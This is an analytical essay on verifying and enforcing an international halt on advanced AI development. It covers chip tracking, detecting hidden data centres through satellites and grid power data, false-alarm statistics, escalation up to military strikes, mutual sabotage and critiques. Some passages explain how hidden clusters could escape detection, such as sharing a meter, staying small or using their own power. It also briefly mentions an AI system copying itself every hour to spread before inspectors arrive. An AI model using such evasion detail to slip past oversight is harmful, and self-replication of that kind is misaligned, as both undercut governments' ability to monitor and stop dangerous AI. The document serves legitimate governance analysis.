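Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they couldn't track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since in the worst case governments could halt production altogether. If it did, the hidden stock couldn't grow, and inspectors would only have to find the chips that had gone missing before the agreement began.

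Every year without tracking adds to that number. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is particularly concerned about smuggling, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records, such as sales or bank data, for investigators to trace. The missing records also make smuggling hard to measure. Governments could add to the problem by stockpiling chips before an agreement takes effect, or by refusing to let inspectors into military data centres.

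The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Because officials see a risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though some US-owned buyers are exempt. BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau that issued the rule, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the shipment limits by renting chips in third countries.

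The choice of those five countries shows where officials suspect leaks, but not how many chips have leaked. The rule is also meant to keep compute away from one country, whereas MIRI's agreement would have the United States and China monitor each other's chips.

Rented chips are less of a problem than smuggled ones because the data centre's owner can identify the customer and cut off access. Barnett therefore recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to use chips over the internet instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large sites. This helps only if the owners check what their customers are training.

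### How small a data centre inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster.

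It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings, although it looked just for large sites and used just public sources. Inspectors with legal powers could demand addresses from the known owners, but they would have to find undeclared sites by other means.

The main sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling units that look too large for the building. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They think inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000,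 although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis. In it, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. There were only four of these smaller sites, and the largest used 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than a program working from public images. But the sample also doesn't show how well the program would find a site that a government had tried to conceal.

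Large sites are few enough to check one by one. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. It estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 in one place would need around 650 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. A hidden stock of that size would almost certainly be spread across many smaller sites.

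Electricity records may reveal small sites better than satellites do. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studies clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's agreement would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes, and it runs day and night. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use that much on average, so the amount alone doesn't identify a cluster. But most businesses use far less at night. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as a cluster's.

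Parshall concludes that a cluster with its own electricity meter would almost always stand out, but one sharing a meter with a much larger customer would not. Inspectors would therefore have to visit large customers that might be hosting one. In many scenarios this would take roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency already makes.

One precedent is the theft of electricity by cannabis growers in British Columbia in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power it billed for, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%. The same success rate might not be enough for AI. If inspectors found 80% of 4,000 hidden clusters, the remaining 800 would still have 12,800 chips.

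But cannabis growers mostly worked separately, while the sites in a hidden training project would belong to one operation. A project with 10,000 chips in groups of 16 would need 625 sites. Even if each site had a 0.5% chance of being discovered, inspectors would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. That site's staff, suppliers and network connections might then lead them to others.

Parshall's results depend on access to a country's electricity data, which the United States could arrange at home but would have to negotiate with China. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own power. It gives good reason to think that inspectors in the United States could find many sites with fewer than 10,000 chips if they visited tens of thousands of buildings. The case is much weaker for finding a project that a government is hiding.

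### What the missing chips could train

A member of the MIRI team behind the agreement has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, while stressing that nobody knows. If each of the world's 20.2 million leading chips counted as one H100-equivalent, 500,000 would be about 2.5% of the total. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Finding 97.5% of all AI chips would be very good by most standards, but if the world's stock doubled before the agreement began, the same rate would leave about a million unmonitored.

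If the chips average 40% of their top speed, as in the earlier example, each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. The table shows how long a single hidden project would take to reach three of the limits.

| Hidden chips in one project | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
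| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 1½ hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

Even at the low end of the guess, a project with all the missing chips could exceed MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP within three days. No inspector would notice in time, so the agreement can't guarantee that everyone stays under the limit. It can only try to stop violators before they reach whatever level is dangerous.

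Arms control's standard of adequate verification can be restated in chips. Let C be the number of operations needed to train a dangerous system, and T the time in seconds from the start of a project until governments stop it. A hidden project with N chips is tolerable if

N < C / (4 × 10^14 × T).

If C is 10^27 and governments need two years, N has to stay below about 40,000 chips. A project with 10,000 chips would be tolerable, but one with 500,000 would not, because governments would have to find and stop it within 58 days. If C is only 10^26, the limit falls to about 4,000 chips, and governments would have less than ten months to stop even the 10,000-chip project.

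These figures depend on how efficiently the project uses its chips. Scher and colleagues assume a number format that roughly doubles an H100's speed, and chips that run at 50% of their peak speed instead of 40%. Then the 10,000 chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in about three years instead of eight, and the number of unmonitored chips a regime could tolerate over two years would fall from 40,000 to about 16,000.

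It also matters who has the missing chips. If 500,000 chips were split evenly among 50 unconnected owners, each owner would need at least eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Many of the missing chips might belong to companies that had neglected the paperwork and had no interest in training anything. An agreement could therefore survive a large number of missing chips if no single project controlled many of them. The worst case is a government that hides several hundred thousand chips and runs them as one project, because a government has the most resources to conceal them and can deny access to inspectors.

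### Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a regime can miss

If better algorithms cut the compute needed to build a dangerous system by some factor each year, the number of hidden chips a regime can tolerate falls by the same factor, even if inspectors remain just as effective.

Estimates of that factor vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of roughly two to six times a year, and MIRI's agreement uses a figure of three. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that it was between two and fifty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about ten by comparing individual models, but the results ranged from two to 400, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's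 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one of the highest overall estimates.

Suppose a regime can tolerate a hidden project with 40,000 chips today. The table shows how quickly that number would shrink at four of these rates.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
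| 3 times | 13,000 | 4,400 | 1,500 |
| 10 times | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| 60 times | 670 | 11 | Less than 1 |

Ho's best guess is that if inspectors had to find sites with 40,000 chips today, in two years they would have to find sites with 400. Those sites would be far smaller than the ones Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect.

Hidden chips also wear out, and without new supplies their number would fall. But if a tenth of them failed each year, about 174,000 of 500,000 would still work after ten years. At that rate, wear would offset algorithmic progress only if progress slowed to about 11% a year.

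Progress during a halt could well be slower than the table suggests, because the estimates come from years in which thousands of researchers worked openly with more and more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. If that pattern holds, a small hidden project would benefit less from new ideas than the averages imply. Ho finds the argument plausible but notes that the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at about 10^18.

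The figure of 60 times a year applies to matching a capability another model already has. Developers who do this can often learn from the earlier model, for instance by training on its answers. In one early case described by Ho, a smaller model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A hidden project trying to build the first superintelligence would have no such model to copy, though it could still use the best models published before the halt to save some of the work.

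The averages can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during a halt would reduce the number of tolerable chips from 40,000 to about 5,600, and inspectors might not learn of the discovery if a hidden project made it.

Governments can respond by lowering the legal limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise them regularly, using tests that show when developers have reached a known level of performance with less compute. MIRI's agreement would let its chief administrator cut the limits immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. But a lower limit makes smaller clusters illegal without helping inspectors find them, so inspectors have more sites to look for, each harder to detect. The number of hidden chips a regime can tolerate stays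 constant only if research into using less compute stops.

### Research that needs few chips

MIRI's agreement would therefore ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or more efficient. Limits on chips would prevent some of this research by restricting experiments. However, an early study cited by MIRI's team found that developers had created and tested about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. If that is typical, the limit on unregistered clusters would directly obstruct only about a third of such research.

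An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, so a hidden project would still need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work at scale. The agreement tries to make this testing harder with a list of approved methods. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors the code, and the inspectors would refuse methods that weren't on the list. A project with its own hidden chips could ignore the list, but it couldn't use monitored data centres for its larger tests.

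Governments could also keep track of the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Inspectors could interview them about their work, and whistleblowers could report secret projects. Other people would probably notice if a few hundred leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same city. But Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that a state unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its classified research programmes.

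Tracking people works only as long as AI research needs them. AI systems already speed up this research at leading companies, and a system that could do most of it alone would let a hidden project run with very few human experts. Barnett therefore counts a model that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous even if it can't do much harm directly.

A model of this kind would also make small clusters a concern. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and MIRI's agreement would leave clusters with up to 1.28 terabytes of chip memory unregistered. If a developer published a model of that size that could do AI research, anyone with an unregistered cluster at the limit could use a copy to develop better algorithms. Inspectors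 would then have to monitor how people run AI as well as how they train it, and a regime that could previously tolerate thousands of hidden chips might not be able to tolerate 16.

If algorithms kept improving without limit, a dangerous system might eventually need only a single consumer graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor the world's home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict the work of a few thousand researchers now than have to choose later between searching every home and giving up on the halt.

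## False alarms and the price of demanding zero

Inspectors need more sensitive tests to find smaller clusters, and more sensitive tests raise more false alarms. A regime that insists on catching every violator will therefore accuse innocent people. It also needs the cooperation of the states and companies it inspects, and may have to use force against those that refuse.

### Eleven alarms and one cheat

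Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres, and one of them is training a forbidden model. Inspectors check them all with a test that catches 99% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. On average it flags 0.99 guilty sites and 9.99 innocent ones, about 11 in all. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is

0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) = 9%.

Because cheating is so rare, ten of the 11 sites the test flags are innocent, even though the test is right about 99% of all sites. If 100 of the 1,000 sites were cheating, the test would flag 99 guilty sites and nine innocent ones, so 92% of the flagged sites would be guilty. The share of accusations that are false therefore rises as a regime gets closer to zero violations.

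Inspectors can make the test more or less sensitive. In the table, the test gives every site a suspicion score, and inspectors flag sites that score above a threshold they choose. The scores of honest and cheating sites follow bell curves of equal width.

| Chance of catching the cheat | Innocent sites flagged, out of 999 | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 71% |
| 99% | 10 | 9% |
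| 99.9% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 99.99% | 175 | 0.6% |

To be certain of catching the cheat, they would have to flag all 1,000 sites.

The US government faced this trade-off when it used lie detectors to look for spies among its employees. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), tests sensitive enough to spot most violators also flag large numbers of innocent people, while tests that rarely flag innocent people miss most of the serious violators. Officials with a long list of suspects can stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or they can pay for slow investigations to find the few real threats, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Lie detectors may still deter some spies and prompt some confessions because people believe the machines work, but it would be harder to convince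 a government with its own AI experts that a flawed test works.

An automated system would run far more tests. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, inspectors' equipment would screen millions of computing jobs a day. At a million jobs a day, even a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about one false alarm a day.

Nuclear inspectors plan for false alarms. In 1977, advisers to the IAEA proposed a numerical goal for the probability of a false alarm, alongside goals for quantity and timing. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that these were provisional guidelines, not requirements.

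### What a second check costs

If the inspectors ran a second, independent test of the same accuracy on the 11 flagged sites, it would flag the cheat again 99% of the time but only about 0.1 innocent sites on average. A site flagged twice has a 91% chance of being guilty, and a site flagged three times has a 99.9% chance. Each extra test adds a chance of missing the cheat, but all three tests would still flag it 97% of the time.

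The second test has to fail for different reasons from the first. An honest site might look suspicious because it runs an unusual but legal scientific program, and the same test would flag it again. If half of the innocent sites failed twice for such reasons, a site flagged twice would be guilty only 16% of the time. Interviewing staff or re-running a sample of the site's work would add more information than repeating the measurement.

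Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter and the agreement's Executive Council approves an inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The process can therefore take six days plus however long the council deliberates.

Six days of checking matter little if a violator needs years, but they could be decisive against the 500,000 hidden chips of the earlier example, which would need 58 days to perform 10^27 operations. If the first alarm came on day 25 and governments needed 30 days to stop the project, they would stop it on day 55 if they acted at once, but on day 61, three days too late, if they checked first. An AI system that copied itself every hour could spread widely before inspectors arrived.

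Governments can avoid this delay by taking a mild step before they are sure. Let p be the probability that a flagged site is guilty, B the benefit of acting against a guilty site and C the cost of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

When p is 9%, acting on an alarm makes sense only if B is more than about ten times C. If a week's pause costs an innocent data centre $10 million, pausing every flagged site makes sense if stopping a violation is worth more than about $100 million. Destroying a $5 billion data centre on the same evidence would make sense only if B were more than about $50 billion, even if nobody died and nobody retaliated. Once a second test has raised p to 91%, B only has to be more than about a tenth of C. A single alarm can therefore justify a pause but rarely a severe penalty, unless the alarms are very reliable.

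OpenAI made the opposite error in June 2026, when it let its hacking test continue after the alarm that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. If the company had paused, it would have lost a few days of testing.

The working draft adds that a check could fail because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip's memory, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Cheats will exploit inspectors who excuse every anomaly as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a deliberate violation. The draft cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate them.

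### Why honest developers might stay out

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence, because obeying the rules no longer guarantees safety from penalties. If honest developers face a probability f of punishment, Becker's condition becomes

(c − f) × s > g.

It also gives them a reason not to join. Let v be what membership of the regime is worth to an honest developer after the cost of compliance, for instance because members may buy advanced chips. The developer joins only if v is greater than f × s, the penalty it expects to pay by mistake. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter cheats but small enough not to frighten away honest members:

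g/(c − f) < s < v/f.

Suppose cheating brings a member $500 million, membership is worth $50 million, and the regime punishes half of cheats and 1% of honest members. Any penalty between about $1.02 billion and $5 billion will then deter cheating without driving honest members out. If the regime instead punishes 5% of honest members, the penalty must exceed $1.11 billion to deter cheating but stay below $1 billion to keep honest members. No penalty can do both, so the regime needs better tests.

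Inspections can also expose secrets. Inspectors who can see what a chip is doing may be able to steal a company's model or a government's military data, and a stolen model could give the thief the capability the regime is meant to contain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests having a program that both sides have examined check the data and report only pass or fail. The working draft would keep confidential data inside the monitored building. The inspecting state would receive only digital fingerprints of the records, which it could use in a later spot check to detect any changes the owner had made to them.

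But a "fail" result alone doesn't show whether the owner cheated or the equipment had a fault. After a false alarm, an honest owner can lose money and may also have to reveal secrets to clear its name. Existing hardware protections are also unreliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a report by Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the relevant security technologies.

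Scher and colleagues limit this intrusion by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, carried out by inspectors both sides have approved. If tests produced 11 alarms a month and each alarm led to an inspection, the country would reach its yearly limit in the second month. The limit makes the agreement easier to join, but it can leave too few inspections to tell false alarms from real ones.

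### Watching individuals

Preventing every violation intrudes most on privacy when anyone could commit one. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers what it would take to prevent every attack if people could build weapons of mass destruction at home. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse such a system, but argues that some technologies might leave no other way to save civilisation.

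Critics fear that a government with this power could crush all opposition and never lose office, which would itself be an irreversible catastrophe. False alarms would also far outnumber real ones. A system that caught all of the roughly 8,000 attackers in the "easy nukes" example and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other people would accuse 800,000 innocent people, so 99% of its suspects would be innocent.

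Under MIRI's draft agreement, governments would watch far fewer people, mainly AI researchers. Besides interviewing them, governments would track where they work, place auditors in some former AI laboratories and punish banned research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. An international centre founded in 1994 gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

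Scher and colleagues concede that these powers could serve authoritarian governments, and propose limiting them through international oversight, narrow legal authority and transparency. They also argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is decades away, people would live under the restrictions all that time to prevent an uncertain danger.

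### From a question to an air strike

Between states, no court can force a violator to stop. MIRI's draft agreement therefore sets out a series of increasingly severe steps.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Request an explanation | Any member state |
| Inspect a suspected site | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Add monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions | The Executive Council, after finding a violation |
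| Sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force | Any member state with "credible evidence"; the council reviews the action afterwards |

The last step, force, can also be used against countries outside the agreement. It must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, except in emergencies. The attacking state must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

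They spell all this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. But the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and inspections require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Neither needs the other's consent to attack, so the agreement makes it easier to use force than to carry out an inspection that might show force is unnecessary.

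A refusal to cooperate would be some evidence of cheating, since honest states have less reason to refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests states could presume that a country which won't cooperate is cheating, as they do in nuclear inspections. But an honest state might also refuse in order to protect military secrets. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to remove weapons that no longer existed.

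### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states would attack each other's AI projects even without an agreement. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, so each state should expect its rivals to disable any project that seems likely to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation.

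The attacks would start with espionage. Covert sabotage might come next, such as corrupting training data so that a model turns out worse than expected, followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would follow only if those failed, though Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. Protecting a large data centre from missiles would be hard, since burying it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building a normal one.

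A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program is enough to spy on most companies, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Their reply is persuasive for a project that fills a large data centre and employs hundreds of people, but much less so for the small hidden projects that better algorithms might make possible.

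The states would also need to agree on what justifies an attack. In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is an obvious trigger, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that assists human researchers from AI that does research entirely by itself, and that distinction could serve as a red line. But AI has already helped one company roughly double its pace, and an outside observer would struggle to tell when human researchers were no longer needed.

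Uncertainty about the line makes mistaken attacks more likely. If each of two rivals had a 2% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed it, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be

1 − 0.98^20 = 33%.

Covert sabotage adds another kind of false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps saboteurs hide their work. A state might therefore blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate. It might also not realise that a rival had attacked it, and so would not be deterred from trying again.

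To keep such incidents from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the sequence of attacks clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks so that they don't have to rely on missiles. *Against racing to AGI* objects that AI may also improve defences against spies and hackers. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. MAIM could buy time while large projects remain easy to find and disrupt, but it is a poor basis for a halt lasting decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last that long.

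### Can anyone verify limits on AI development?

All these enforcement plans assume that states can find out what their rivals are doing. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that they can't. Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, accepts that governments can regulate how companies use AI within their own borders, but he objects to worldwide limits on developing more capable systems.

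Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, reactors and uranium. Koonin thinks AI inspectors would have nothing equivalent to look for. The research is public, companies sell the chips openly, and anyone can copy a model in seconds. A determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", and he says a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks from the outside just like one forecasting the weather.

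That example understates how much computing the task takes. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times MIRI's proposed limit. At the rate used earlier, that would occupy 6,000 H100s for a month and cost nearly $9 million at $2 an hour per chip. A cloud company would notice such a customer, and the law could require it to ask what the chips were for.

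*Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared a year before Koonin's paper, but it contains the main answer to his argument. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, because these have a large physical footprint. Inspectors could attach devices that record the data passing between chips, measure power use, and re-run samples of the work to see whether they match what the owner declared. These checks would give different results for a weather forecast and a training run, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge a data centre from the outside. Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal projects that the devices missed.

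The working draft adds that a violator who wants to stay hidden has to evade inspectors every time, so inspectors need to catch only one violation. They need good evidence of it, though, because the violator will try to pass it off as a fault.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Koonin is therefore right that states couldn't confidently verify a broad agreement today, but he hasn't shown that they never could. His argument is strongest for projects that need few chips, and will get stronger if better algorithms keep reducing the number needed.

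Koonin also doubts that states would keep their promises even if inspectors could check them. Countries have repeatedly missed their greenhouse gas targets, and AI offers military power as well as wealth. He argues that democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret. Voters would also press their governments to abandon the limits, because AI could bring better medicine and higher incomes.

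*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political will. Scher and colleagues try to explain where it would come from. They argue that a state that secretly built superintelligence would endanger its own people along with everyone else. If leaders believe this, the comparison with greenhouse gases is weak, because a country that pollutes gets most of the benefit and only a small part of the harm. If leaders instead think they could control superintelligence, Koonin's prediction is much more plausible.

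He would rather invest in defences, keep the United States in the lead, require American developers to document their systems for the government, and negotiate narrow international agreements. The agreements he suggests include bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. Honest states would give up little under these bans, but the bans would not necessarily be easier to verify, since someone could misuse an existing model on a few chips. His best example is checking orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. That works because inspectors can watch the companies that make the DNA, whatever software the customer used.

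### Responding in proportion

Regulators can respond to small violations without punishing them severely. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators respond to every violation they find, starting with persuasion, then a warning, then fines, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. The regulator moves up a step when the company keeps violating the rules and back down when it complies. Ayres and Braithwaite expected persuasion to resolve most cases, because companies would know they could eventually lose their licences.

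This approach makes false alarms much less harmful. In the example with 1,000 data centres, the regulator would write to all 11 flagged sites, and ten innocent owners would lose a few hours explaining themselves. By the time it considered revoking a licence, it would have the results of several checks. Honest companies would also have less reason to stay out or hide their mistakes.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar sequence for handling ambiguous findings between states. It starts with a request for clarification, then moves to a closer investigation of the suspicious site, and then to more intrusive checks. States could also impose a partial penalty when the evidence is incomplete, so that no state could build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones.

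Graduated responses suit violations that do limited harm, that companies can correct and that regulators see repeatedly. Missing chatbot notices, late incident reports and most skipped tests fit this description. The regulator still needs enough staff to carry out its threats, or widespread violations could overwhelm it.

The approach is too slow when a violator needs only one success, and a calculating violator would keep working through the early steps. If a regulator allowed 30 days for each of four steps, all four would take four months, and the project that needed 58 days would finish during the second step.

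For fast and dangerous violations, the regulator can stop the activity first and decide on punishment later. It could pause a flagged training run within hours, investigate, and compensate the owner if the alarm proved false. Paying $10 million to each of ten innocent sites would cost $100 million per round of testing, which is expensive but may be worth it to prevent a catastrophe. Compensation would also make honest developers more willing to join.

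But a regulator can only pause data centres it knows about and can switch off. A government running a hidden project can deny accusations, refuse inspections and endure sanctions. Other states would then have to choose between tolerating the project and attacking it, quite possibly without being sure it exists.
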